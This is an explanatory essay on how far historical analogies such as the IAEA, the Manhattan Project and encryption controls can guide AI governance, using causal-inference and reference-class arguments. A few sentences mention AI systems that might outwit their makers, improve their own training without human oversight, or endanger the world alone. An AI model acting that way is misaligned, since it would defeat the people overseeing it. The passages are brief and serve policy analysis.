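# Limits of historical analogies for governing transformative technologies without precedent

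## What historical analogies are asked to do in technology policy

A historical analogy is an inference that a present case, because it resembles a past one in some respects, will also resemble it in another. Governments, companies and scholars reason this way when they have to make rules for a technology before anyone knows what it will do. They do it most with transformative technologies, those whose effects on society are on the scale of the industrial revolution or the atomic bomb, because direct experience is scarce and a wrong guess could do great harm. The best-known comparisons are with nuclear weapons, and many others are with biotechnology. People now apply most of these comparisons to AI.

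Someone who proposes to copy an old institution usually assumes that it worked, meaning that things would have gone worse without it, and that a copy would work again. Both assumptions are causal claims, and statisticians, political scientists and historians have argued for decades, mostly without AI in mind, over how far a historical record can support such claims.

### Proposals drawn from the nuclear age

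One proposal with wide diplomatic backing is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 22 leaders had endorsed the text, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France had not, and the text is not binding.

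The two sponsors themselves made the nuclear comparison. Støre likened the proposed body to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Stubb told Politico that he too would prefer something like the IAEA inside the UN, though he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely for its UN label (relayed by DC News, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). Five days before the launch, a candidate for UN secretary-general had called for AI regulation akin to that of nuclear weapons, according to an AFP headline in Digital Journal (*Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

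By 2024, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had proposed an IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

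Other people look to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, traced the comparison through American policy. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged in its 2024 report that the country set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for and acquire advanced AI. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks the framing misdirects policy and wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers.

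A third model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have run jointly since 1954. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, invoked it in Paris in February 2025. She was announcing a European plan to invest in very large AI computing centres that researchers and companies could share.

All three models date from between 1942 and 1957, but they have different purposes. Inspectors are meant to prevent certain uses of a technology, while a crash programme is meant to develop it sooner. A resemblance in some way between AI and nuclear physics does not establish which model to copy.

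### Describing, suggesting, persuading and predicting

People use these comparisons for four purposes, and the purposes need very different amounts of evidence.

The least demanding use of a historical analogy is description. Klyman and Piliero point out that a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, that an advanced AI model requires advanced chips, and that in each case few actors control the supply. Anyone can check this by looking at the two technologies. Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of a few company heads to release a model that others could use for harm. She thinks the nuclear analogy is useful insofar as it draws attention to that concentration of responsibility. Neither comparison depends on whether any nuclear policy succeeded.

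Policymakers can also use analogies to find options. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero propose a similar arrangement in which states would notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. They also recall that the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviets. These cryptographic locks prevent anyone without the code from using a weapon. It would be worth looking for AI safety devices that a state would likewise want its rivals to have, even if no such lock had ever stopped a launch.

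A third use of analogies is persuasion. When leading AI scientists signed a statement in 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, they were telling the public how seriously to take it. Wright's phrase persuades in a similar way but emphasizes national effort. Such comparisons may move people for good or bad reasons, and their persuasiveness is not evidence of what any policy would do.

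When an analogy is used for prediction, the claim is that a policy will have a certain effect because a similar policy had that effect before. A single word often carries this causal claim. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, nonetheless write that Washington and Moscow "succeeded in evading nuclear catastrophe through dialogue", and that the United States and China can likewise avert the worst outcomes from AI. The rivals talked and no nuclear war followed, but "through" adds the claim that the first caused the second. Dialogue may have helped prevent war, but so may deterrence, luck and the caution of particular leaders, and the analogy supports the prediction only if dialogue made the difference.

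Of the uses of historical analogy, only prediction requires someone to have identified what caused the earlier outcome. In practice, though, people mix these uses. An official who finds an idea in the history of nuclear policy has an option to consider. If she then recommends it because it worked before, she is predicting that it will work again, often without anyone noticing the change.

A historical analogy differs from a metaphor and from a case study. A metaphor describes one thing as another without any inference about how events will go, as when journalists call an AI developer a new Oppenheimer, after the physicist known as the father of the atomic bomb. A case study closely examines one episode, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. It need not mention any other technology. The proposal for an AI inspectorate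 modelled on the IAEA rests on a historical analogy: nuclear programmes and AI both depend on scarce physical inputs and both threaten catastrophe, so an international inspectorate could help with AI as it did with nuclear programmes.

A precedent is stronger than an ordinary analogy because the past case is similar enough to the present one, in the features that matter, to support a prediction. Klyman and Piliero offer a fair candidate. They want the United States and China to promise limits on the use of AI in influence operations, and they cite the 2015 pledge in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping renounced cyber operations to steal intellectual property. Both cases involve the same two states, and the forbidden conduct is again digital and hard to see from outside. The pledge is therefore decent evidence that the two governments could agree on such a text, but its mere existence is little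 evidence of whether they would keep it. Writers on AI policy use the word "precedent" much more freely, often for any past case that comes to mind.

### What it means for a policy to have an effect

Suppose that a factory has 20 accidents in one year. It then adopts a rule that workers must switch off a machine before cleaning it, and in the second year it has 12 accidents. (The figures are invented for illustration.) It is tempting to conclude that the rule prevented eight accidents. But the effect of the rule is the number of accidents in the second year with the rule, minus the number in that same second year without it:

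effect = Y₁ − Y₀

The factory's books record Y₁, which is 12, but not Y₀. The 20 accidents of the first year are only a guess at Y₀, and possibly a bad one.

| What else changed in the second year | Accidents without the rule (Y₀, never observed) | Accidents with the rule (Y₁) | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of importance | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Orders fell and the machines ran less | 13 | 12 | −1 |
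| Many untrained workers joined | 26 | 12 | −14 |
| Orders collapsed, and the rule itself caused some accidents | 10 | 12 | +2 |

All four rows fit the records equally well. In the last row the rule did harm, although accidents fell by 40 per cent after its adoption.

The missing number is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different policy or none. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), the statistician Paul Holland used the name "fundamental problem of causal inference" for the fact that nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment at the same time. Better record-keeping can't solve this problem, because the second outcome never happened.

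A policy's effect is even harder to judge when there is a confounder, a factor that influences both whether people adopt the policy and how things turn out. Suppose the factory's new director worries a great deal about safety, so she brings in the rule and replaces the oldest machines in the same month. Her concern for safety is a confounder. Comparing factories would raise the same problem, since those with careful directors would tend to have both the rule and newer machines. Similarly, states may be readiest to sign a treaty when they already have little wish to do what it forbids.

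Identifying a cause requires enough evidence and strong enough assumptions to separate a policy's effect from rival explanations. Holland described two general approaches. The first assumes that units are so alike, or so stable over time, that one observation can stand in for another. An engineer who flips a switch twice and watches the same lamp makes this assumption, and it is usually safe. The second estimates an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one. Suppose a regulator tosses a coin for each of 200 factories and imposes a rule on those that get heads. The coin tosses are unrelated to the directors' characters or the age of the machines, so the difference between the two groups' average accident counts estimates the rule's average effect.

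Students of nuclear policy cannot use either method for the question that interests them most. There has been only one IAEA, and governments did not create it at random. The years before 1957 are also a poor guide to what later years would have been like without the agency, because the arsenals, the alliances and the number of countries able to build a reactor all changed in the meantime. Researchers have other methods, some of them ingenious, but all of them require some estimate of what would have happened without the agency.

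### Opposite policies from one history

In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), the columnist Rob Maness treats the nuclear record as a success to build on, and he wants governments to apply its lessons to AI.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see failure in the same decades. Michaela Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of complying with arms control, while American institutions ruled out any cheating in return. They expect China to treat an AI agreement as the Soviets treated theirs. They also call Atoms for Peace "a rather discouraging precedent". This was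 President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use, and it led to the creation of the IAEA. Some of the technology and some of the trained people ended up in weapons programmes, so they reason that an international framework for AI would spread what it was supposed to contain. They disclose that the AI system Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, from ideas worked out in conversation with one of them. They recommend that the United States deny chips, software and talent to its adversaries and otherwise develop AI as fast as it can.

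Much of what Dodge and Hochberg report about the past could be true without their conclusion following. A treaty that one party violates may still leave both with fewer weapons than they would have built with no treaty. Inspectors and spies can observe compliance, at least in part, but judging the treaty's effect requires estimating the arsenals that would have existed without it. Similarly, some Atoms for Peace recipients later sought bombs, but to conclude that the programme sped up the spread of weapons, one has to estimate how many countries would have built them anyway, and how soon.

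An admirer of the IAEA needs the same estimate but expects it to come out the other way, and neither side can look it up. Dodge and Hochberg's own case also has some internal tension. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that treaties can count and cap, yet they use the history of weapons treaties to forecast how an AI treaty would fare. They add the condition that this history bears on AI to the extent that AI is an element of state power akin to weapons, but people disagree about how far that is true.

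LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a third policy from the same history. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they argue that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, the harder and more urgent work is to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks.

### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

A general argument against basing predictions on such histories has three premises. First, only a handful of technologies have had effects on the scale of the atomic bomb, and even fewer have been the subject of a serious attempt at international control. Second, causes cannot be identified from so few cases, because the cases differ in more ways than there are cases, and any of those differences might explain why one went well and another badly. Third, even when a cause has been identified, its effect in one setting may be absent, weaker or reversed in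 another. If all three premises hold, governments can seldom use a historical analogy to predict what a policy will do to a technology without precedent.

Each premise can be challenged. The number of cases depends on what counts as a case, and there is far more material on inspection regimes in general, or on how firms respond to licensing, than on world-changing technologies alone. A single episode may also contain a great deal of evidence about why things happened, in minutes, letters and the order of events, so a count of cases understates what historians know. Even if both replies succeed, they do not refute the third premise, because we could know exactly why a policy worked in 1960 and it could still fail on something new.

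That last premise depends on the details of the technologies being compared. Klyman and Piliero explain that nuclear inspectors benefit from a fairly clear line between peaceful and military work. A power plant can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so either activity is a warning sign. With AI, they argue, the same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so inspectors have no distinct activity to look for. Even if somebody proved that IAEA inspections had kept several countries from building the bomb, a designer of an AI agency would still have to ask how much of that success depended on the line between peaceful and military work.

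## When a technology counts as having no precedent

The sceptical argument concerns technologies without precedent, a phrase people use in at least three senses. A technology may be new in kind, doing something that no earlier one did. It may be new in scale, able to cause more harm or bring more benefit than anything before it. Or it may be new in the governance it would need, because the usual tools, such as licensing, liability, inspection and treaties, would not work on it. The usual tools often still work on a technology that is new in kind or scale, and its newness matters to a policymaker mainly when they fail.

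### Newness in kind, in scale and in governance

The atomic bomb of 1945 comes closest to being new in every sense. No earlier weapon drew its energy from splitting atomic nuclei. Whether its scale was new is less clear. The firebombing of Tokyo that March killed roughly as many people as the bomb did at Hiroshima, but it took some 300 aircraft rather than a single bomb. On governance, an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. Governments could still draw on experience, since they had negotiated limits on battleships in 1922 and knew how to write treaties and control exports.

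Gene editing has more precedent. Breeders have altered plants and animals for thousands of years, and genetic engineers were moving genes between organisms decades before CRISPR. That tool, which dates from 2012, cuts DNA at a chosen place and made the work cheap and precise. Editing a human embryo is newer in kind, because the change passes to descendants who had no say in it. The effects of gene editing have been small so far, though an engineered pathogen could change that. Much of the oversight comes from bodies that already existed, such as research ethics committees and drug regulators.

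The internet created a new kind of danger that was handled by fairly ordinary means, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Software worms that spread by themselves through networks had no earlier counterpart, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. The first draft of a 1995 Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

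Advanced AI is the hardest of the four to classify, because much of the case for its novelty concerns superintelligent systems that nobody has built yet. The Modern War Institute essay identifies two differences from nuclear weapons that would matter for governance. First, nuclear security means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Second, nuclear tests can be detected even when they are secret, but no state is likely to have a comparable way to detect a rival's superintelligence. British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet Union's secret first bomb test within weeks. If both points are right, AI is a new kind of technology and also needs new forms of governance.

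Other writers doubt that any technology stays ungovernable. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) reviews writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that history contains no true singularities, only rapid shifts that institutions eventually absorbed. This is some reason for calm about the very long run. It is weaker evidence about the next 20 years, because by Makrehchi's own account the governance of printing took decades, and the list can only include events that humanity survived.

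### The reference class problem

People usually estimate how a new case will go by grouping it with past cases, called the reference class, and looking at how those went. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old man will live to 85. He smokes, he runs marathons and his parents both lived past 90. He belongs to countless reference classes, and an estimate based on smokers will differ from one based on marathon runners.

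The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for insurers, but a narrower class contains fewer cases, and a full description of one person fits nobody else. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a class affects every serious account of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief, because people still need to know which evidence should guide the belief.

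Makrehchi likens AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its economic effects, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in how it spreads. He treats these comparisons as complementary, which works well enough for description but less well for a specific forecast, such as whether societies will refrain from using a technology they are able to use.

Some of the past cases in the table below come from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collects examples of restraint. It lists three cases that the group has investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and others that the group considers plausible but has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon. On its own, this list would overstate how common restraint is because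 it leaves out the technologies that everyone adopted, so the table adds several of those.

The coding is illustrative and follows four rules:

- A technology counts as substantially restrained if, over the past ten years, most of the states or organisations able to use it for its main purpose have held back. Ordinary licences and safety rules do not count as restraint.
- A weapon is something that people make mainly to kill or destroy.
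- A dual-use technology relies on materials, equipment or knowledge that have large civilian uses and can also do deliberate harm.
- A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of the economy use and that leads to many further inventions.

| Technology | Restrained? | Weapon | Dual-use | General-purpose | Reason for the judgement on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nine states have them; many more could build them |
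| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly all states have renounced them, with some violations |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly all states have renounced them; the Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Machine guns | No | Yes | No | No | Nearly every army has them |
| Dynamite | No | No | Yes | No | Mining and building firms could buy it under licence |
| Nuclear power | No | No | Yes | No | Some states forbid it, but most of the largest economies run reactors |
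| Encryption | No | No | Yes | No | American limits on it in the 1990s did not last |
| Computers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Use is nearly universal |
| The internet | No | No | Yes | Yes | Many states censor it, but very few keep their people off it |
| Electricity | No | No | No | Yes | Use is nearly universal |
| Heritable human gene editing | Yes | No | No | No | Many countries forbid it, and few attempts have come to light |
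| Solar geoengineering | Yes | No | No | No | No state has deployed it |

The share restrained depends heavily on the class.

| Reference class | Restrained | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Dual-use technologies | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| General-purpose technologies | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| All twelve | 5 of 12 | 42% |

An analyst could defend placing AI in any of these rows, because it has military uses, can do both good and harm, and may spread through the whole economy. Following Reichenbach's advice, the analyst would choose the class of technologies that are both dual-use and general-purpose. Only computers and the internet belong to that class, and neither was restrained. If the analyst narrows the class further, to technologies that their leading developers warned might cause human extinction, AI may be its only member.

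Changing a single judgement also changes the shares. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* treats nuclear power as a case of restraint, citing Italy's ban and American safety rules that raised construction costs tenfold. With that coding, the dual-use share rises from 38 to 50 per cent. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could also count as one case instead of three, since the same diplomats wrote many of the rules for all of them. The share for weapons then falls to one in two, and the dual-use share falls to one in six if nuclear power is coded "no" again.

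Restraint is also hard to identify. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines its cases as those in which some actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms to others. To apply that definition, a researcher has to know why the actor held back, which is already a causal judgement. The table records only whether actors held back, so it mixes real restraint with cases in which few people yet wanted the technology. AI Impacts finds it unsurprising that nobody has deployed geoengineering, even though it estimates benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, because the method works within months or years and the costs of warming are not yet very high. Its main doubt about all three investigated cases is that no single actor may have been able to capture the gains.

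*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small for someone who has to predict thousands of outcomes at once, but cannot settle the right class for any individual case. Better statistics would therefore help a bank with a million borrowers, but not a government deciding how to regulate AI, which is an individual case.

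### The case for treating AI as normal

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the sceptical argument's assumption that AI lacks a good precedent. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They use the phrase to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They think people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

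They distinguish four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide to adopt those products, and over a longer period whole organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, so a sudden jump in what models can do does not produce an equally sudden change in the economy.

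Electricity is the main example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, economists still could not find the benefits of electric power in productivity figures. Factory owners who only installed electric motors gained little. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Each industry had to learn this by experiment.

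Narayanan and Kapoor find signs of similar delays in AI. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But most people used AI so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a PC did. Adoption has been even slower where errors can have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that used, as one of its inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

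This choice of reference class shapes the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They think accidents caused by civilian AI should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. States raced to build bombs but not unsafe reactors, because the harm from a reactor accident would fall mostly at home. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did compete by neglecting safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this race ended once regulation made the companies bear the cost. They therefore want regulators to work sector by sector and to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few hands because they expect that to concentrate power and leave everyone else poorly defended.

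These are causal claims about the past, so they need the same support as claims about the IAEA. That support should be easier to find because the record on industrial safety is much larger than the record on nuclear inspection. The essay also faces the reference class problem. It acknowledges that regulators and markets have done poorly with social media, where tracing a harm to a particular product is very hard. It predicts that some AI applications will resemble transport and others will resemble social media, and it excludes military AI.

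### Does slow diffusion settle the matter?

Critics have mostly accepted the economic forecast and questioned how much follows from it. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but the essay calls it a non sequitur to infer from this that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Gradual early change can still lead to an unfamiliar outcome, which Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede. They say that trying to predict electricity or computers at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile, and they decline to look beyond the period they describe.

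The journalist Derek Thompson makes a similar point about danger in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them about jobs, noting that in the spring of 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate. He disagrees with them about cyberattacks and biological weapons. He argues that AI systems acquire abilities their developers did not foresee, so past patterns are a poor guide to the risks, and governments may have to stop companies from selling some products.

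Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their view of misuse never depended on slow diffusion. An attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on this question Kapoor and Narayanan cite a different precedent. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could use these tools, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a core part of defence.

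This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it narrows the conclusion. Electricity is a precedent for how fast firms will reorganise, but has little bearing on how much damage a hostile group could do. The precedent of the automated tools depends on defenders being able to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. The older tools mostly found flaws and left people to do the rest. If an AI system could go from finding a flaw to breaking into thousands of hospitals without skilled help, defenders might no longer have time to make repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and do not think the transition will be smooth by default.

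Fast progress in AI capabilities does not by itself refute the diffusion argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor say would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. Evidence about use is more relevant. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said in 2025 that about a year after the first reasoning models appeared, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 per cent of paying users were using them on a given day. This shows a lag between capability and use, but a company can raise such a figure overnight by making the better model the default. Radiology is a stronger example. A writer sympathetic to the thesis notes in Prospect that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than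 when he said it.

The labour figures that Thompson accepts are the most recent of this evidence, and they fit slow diffusion. But they are national averages, which would barely show a rapid change confined to one occupation or to new graduates. Slow diffusion seems more likely in hospitals and factories than in software, where a company can start using a new tool without new buildings or much new equipment. AI development is the extreme case, because the firms that build the best models can use them first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation there to increase gradually. Makrehchi would count it as evidence of a break if AI systems began to improve their own training substantially without human oversight.

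### The objection that everything is unique

Someone might object that the sceptical argument rules out too much. Every technology is new in some respect, so if newness prevented prediction, engineers, insurers and regulators could not learn from earlier technologies, as they plainly do.

The objection is sound against anyone who treats all new features alike. Whether a technology has a precedent depends on which of its new features matter to the policy in question. An electric car has a new motor, fuel and sound, but none of these affects how a seat belt works. The belt holds a body in place when the car stops suddenly, and an electric car stops as suddenly as any other, so decades of experience with petrol cars are an excellent precedent for a law that requires seat belts. The same experience is useless for a law that limits exhaust emissions, because an electric car has no exhaust.

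If a policy's effect depends on features that no earlier technology shared, the past contains no evidence from which to estimate that effect. Statisticians would say that the old and new settings lack overlap. If the effect doesn't depend on the new features, the old evidence still applies, however novel the technology is. A new scale of danger can be a distraction for the same reason, since a danger ten times larger makes it more important that a policy works but only sometimes changes whether it does.

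Whether AI has a useful precedent depends on the policy. Liability law works best when a court can trace an injury to a product, so it has good precedents for self-driving cars and poor ones for systems that influence what millions of people read. Reactor licensing depends partly on regulators being able to tell when someone is building a reactor. AI Impacts points out that an American company that starts to build a nuclear plant is soon detected, while a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. If powerful AI turns out to need large facilities and easily tracked equipment, the lessons of nuclear power will apply better.

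AI Impacts also notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount in use. Two nuclear plants were about twice as dangerous as one, and a regulator who prevented most of the bad outcomes had done a good job. If one AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as nuclear safety rules have worked would not be good enough, even if inspectors could see everything.

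These judgements all rely on an explanation of why the policy worked before. The seat belt's success is easy to explain because engineers have measured thousands of times what happens to a body in a crash. The success of reactor licensing is harder to explain because visible construction sites, public fear, cautious utilities and the small number of firms may all have contributed. People who disagree about how much each factor mattered will disagree about whether AI has a precedent, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

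## Why comparing a few technologies cannot isolate a cause

To find out which factor made a policy work, studies that draw lessons for AI from history often compare four or five technologies, some that governments handled well and some badly, and look for what the successes have in common. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of such comparisons in *A System of Logic* (1843), but he thought nobody should apply it to politics.

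### Mill's methods and what they assume

Mill's method of agreement starts from cases with the same outcome. If they have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. Suppose three factories each halve their accidents in a year. The first has bought new machines, the second has a strict new director and the third has lost half its orders, but all three have told workers to switch off a machine before cleaning it. The method of agreement identifies this rule as the cause of the reduction.

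The method of difference compares a case in which an outcome occurs with one in which it does not. If the two cases are alike in every circumstance except one, that circumstance is the cause or an indispensable part of it. A chemist can create such a pair by preparing two identical samples and adding a substance to one of them, but a historian has to find a pair that already exists.

Both methods work by elimination, which makes them very powerful when their assumptions hold. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), points out that the method of difference can establish a cause from only two observations. But political events seldom satisfy the assumptions. Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), lists four of them: a cause always produces its effect, there is no measurement error, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact.

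The factory comparison depends heavily on these assumptions. New machines could have halved the accidents at one factory, a strict director at another and a drop in orders at the third, in which case the rule may have done nothing. Conversely, if a fourth factory adopted the rule and then had an unlucky year, the method would permanently eliminate the rule as a cause, even if it prevents half of all accidents on average. A miscount of the accidents could have the same effect. The rule might also help only where workers can reach the switch, and the switch might do nothing without the rule. Finally, the investigator must have listed every factor that could matter, because they cannot eliminate one they have not thought of.

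Mill himself said that using his method of difference in political science was "completely out of the question", because no two societies are alike enough. He also mocked people who argue that something cannot have made one country prosper because another prospered without it, and said they should be sent back to study one of the easier physical sciences.

Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), states the difficulty in terms of counterfactuals. Suppose that technology A had a certain policy and technology B did not. The comparison uses B's outcome in place of A's missing counterfactual:

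effect on A = Y₁(A) − Y₀(A)

comparison = Y₁(A) − Y₀(B)

Comparing technology A, which was subject to a policy, with technology B, which was not, reveals the policy's effect only if both would have fared identically without it. Seawright tests this kind of comparison on two conservative American billionaires, David Koch and John Menard, asking why Koch has been more open about his politics. One explanation is that Menard owns a chain of shops that customers could boycott. But the men also differ in family background, home city and social circle, any of which might explain the difference. Seawright concludes that if the method fails for people with so much in common, it has little chance elsewhere in the social sciences. Nuclear reactors and genomes have much less in common than the two men, so comparing them is unlikely to isolate a policy's effect.

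### Many variables, few cases

In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (1971) gave the main difficulty with such comparisons its usual name, "many variables, small number of cases". With thousands of cases, a researcher can hold other factors constant by dividing the cases into groups that are alike in those factors. To learn whether education makes people more politically active, for example, she can compare people of the same age, since younger generations have had more schooling. She can then divide each age group by income, and continue with other factors until the groups are too small to compare. With only four technologies, the groups become too small almost at once, because one even split leaves only two in each.

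Lijphart still defended comparison. He thought Mill had set too strict a standard, and he recommended four remedies: find more cases, merge variables that measure much the same thing, choose cases that are alike in most respects, and concentrate on theoretically important variables. When time and money are short, he thought, a close comparison of a few cases may be worth more than a superficial study of many. Ideally, the comparison would produce hypotheses that researchers would then test on as large a sample as possible, but there may never be a large sample of transformative technologies.

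### Four technologies compared

Vermeer (2024) compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He tabulates four features: whether a technology posed security or safety risks, whether it was dual-use, whether newcomers faced high barriers to developing it, and whether it involved controllable physical assets. He also stresses cooperation between government and the private sector, and lasting consensus on norms.

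He considers the governance of nuclear technology mostly successful. Dozens of states could have acquired nuclear weapons but only ten have, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. He says governments agreed that security interests should come first and concentrated on things they could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles.

The internet may be the best case for governance led by the private sector. The American government funded the early research and was an important early customer, but it left the design to engineers, who circulated their ideas in open documents called requests for comment. In 1995 the National Science Foundation gave up some government control when it stopped funding the network it had managed and handed the infrastructure to private companies. The engineers' standards body later refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful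 interception easier. Vermeer declines to say whether more government control would have been better. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a new technology's design is easy to change before anyone can see the risks, but hard to change by the time they are clear.

Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside the American government used it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and businesses began to want encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to end public funding for the research and warned that a scientific symposium would break arms-export rules. After bad publicity and hearings in Congress, the agency began talks with universities in 1979, and they accepted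 a limited security review of their work.

This agreement did not last. The government classed encryption as a munition and restricted exports of strong products unless they allowed for key escrow, in which someone kept a spare key for authorised requests. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but left spare keys with official agencies. Technology firms and civil-liberties groups fought the plan, and very few people bought phones with the chip. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops had come to need strong encryption. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits then weakened the controls, and within a few years the government had dropped most of them. By Vermeer's account, determined users had obtained strong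 encryption anyway, and there is some evidence that American firms lost sales to foreign rivals. The weak "export-grade" versions also left security holes, some of which came to light as late as 2023.

Vermeer identifies both a success and a failure in the governance of genetic engineering. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had agreed on safety rules. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in breach of his country's regulations.

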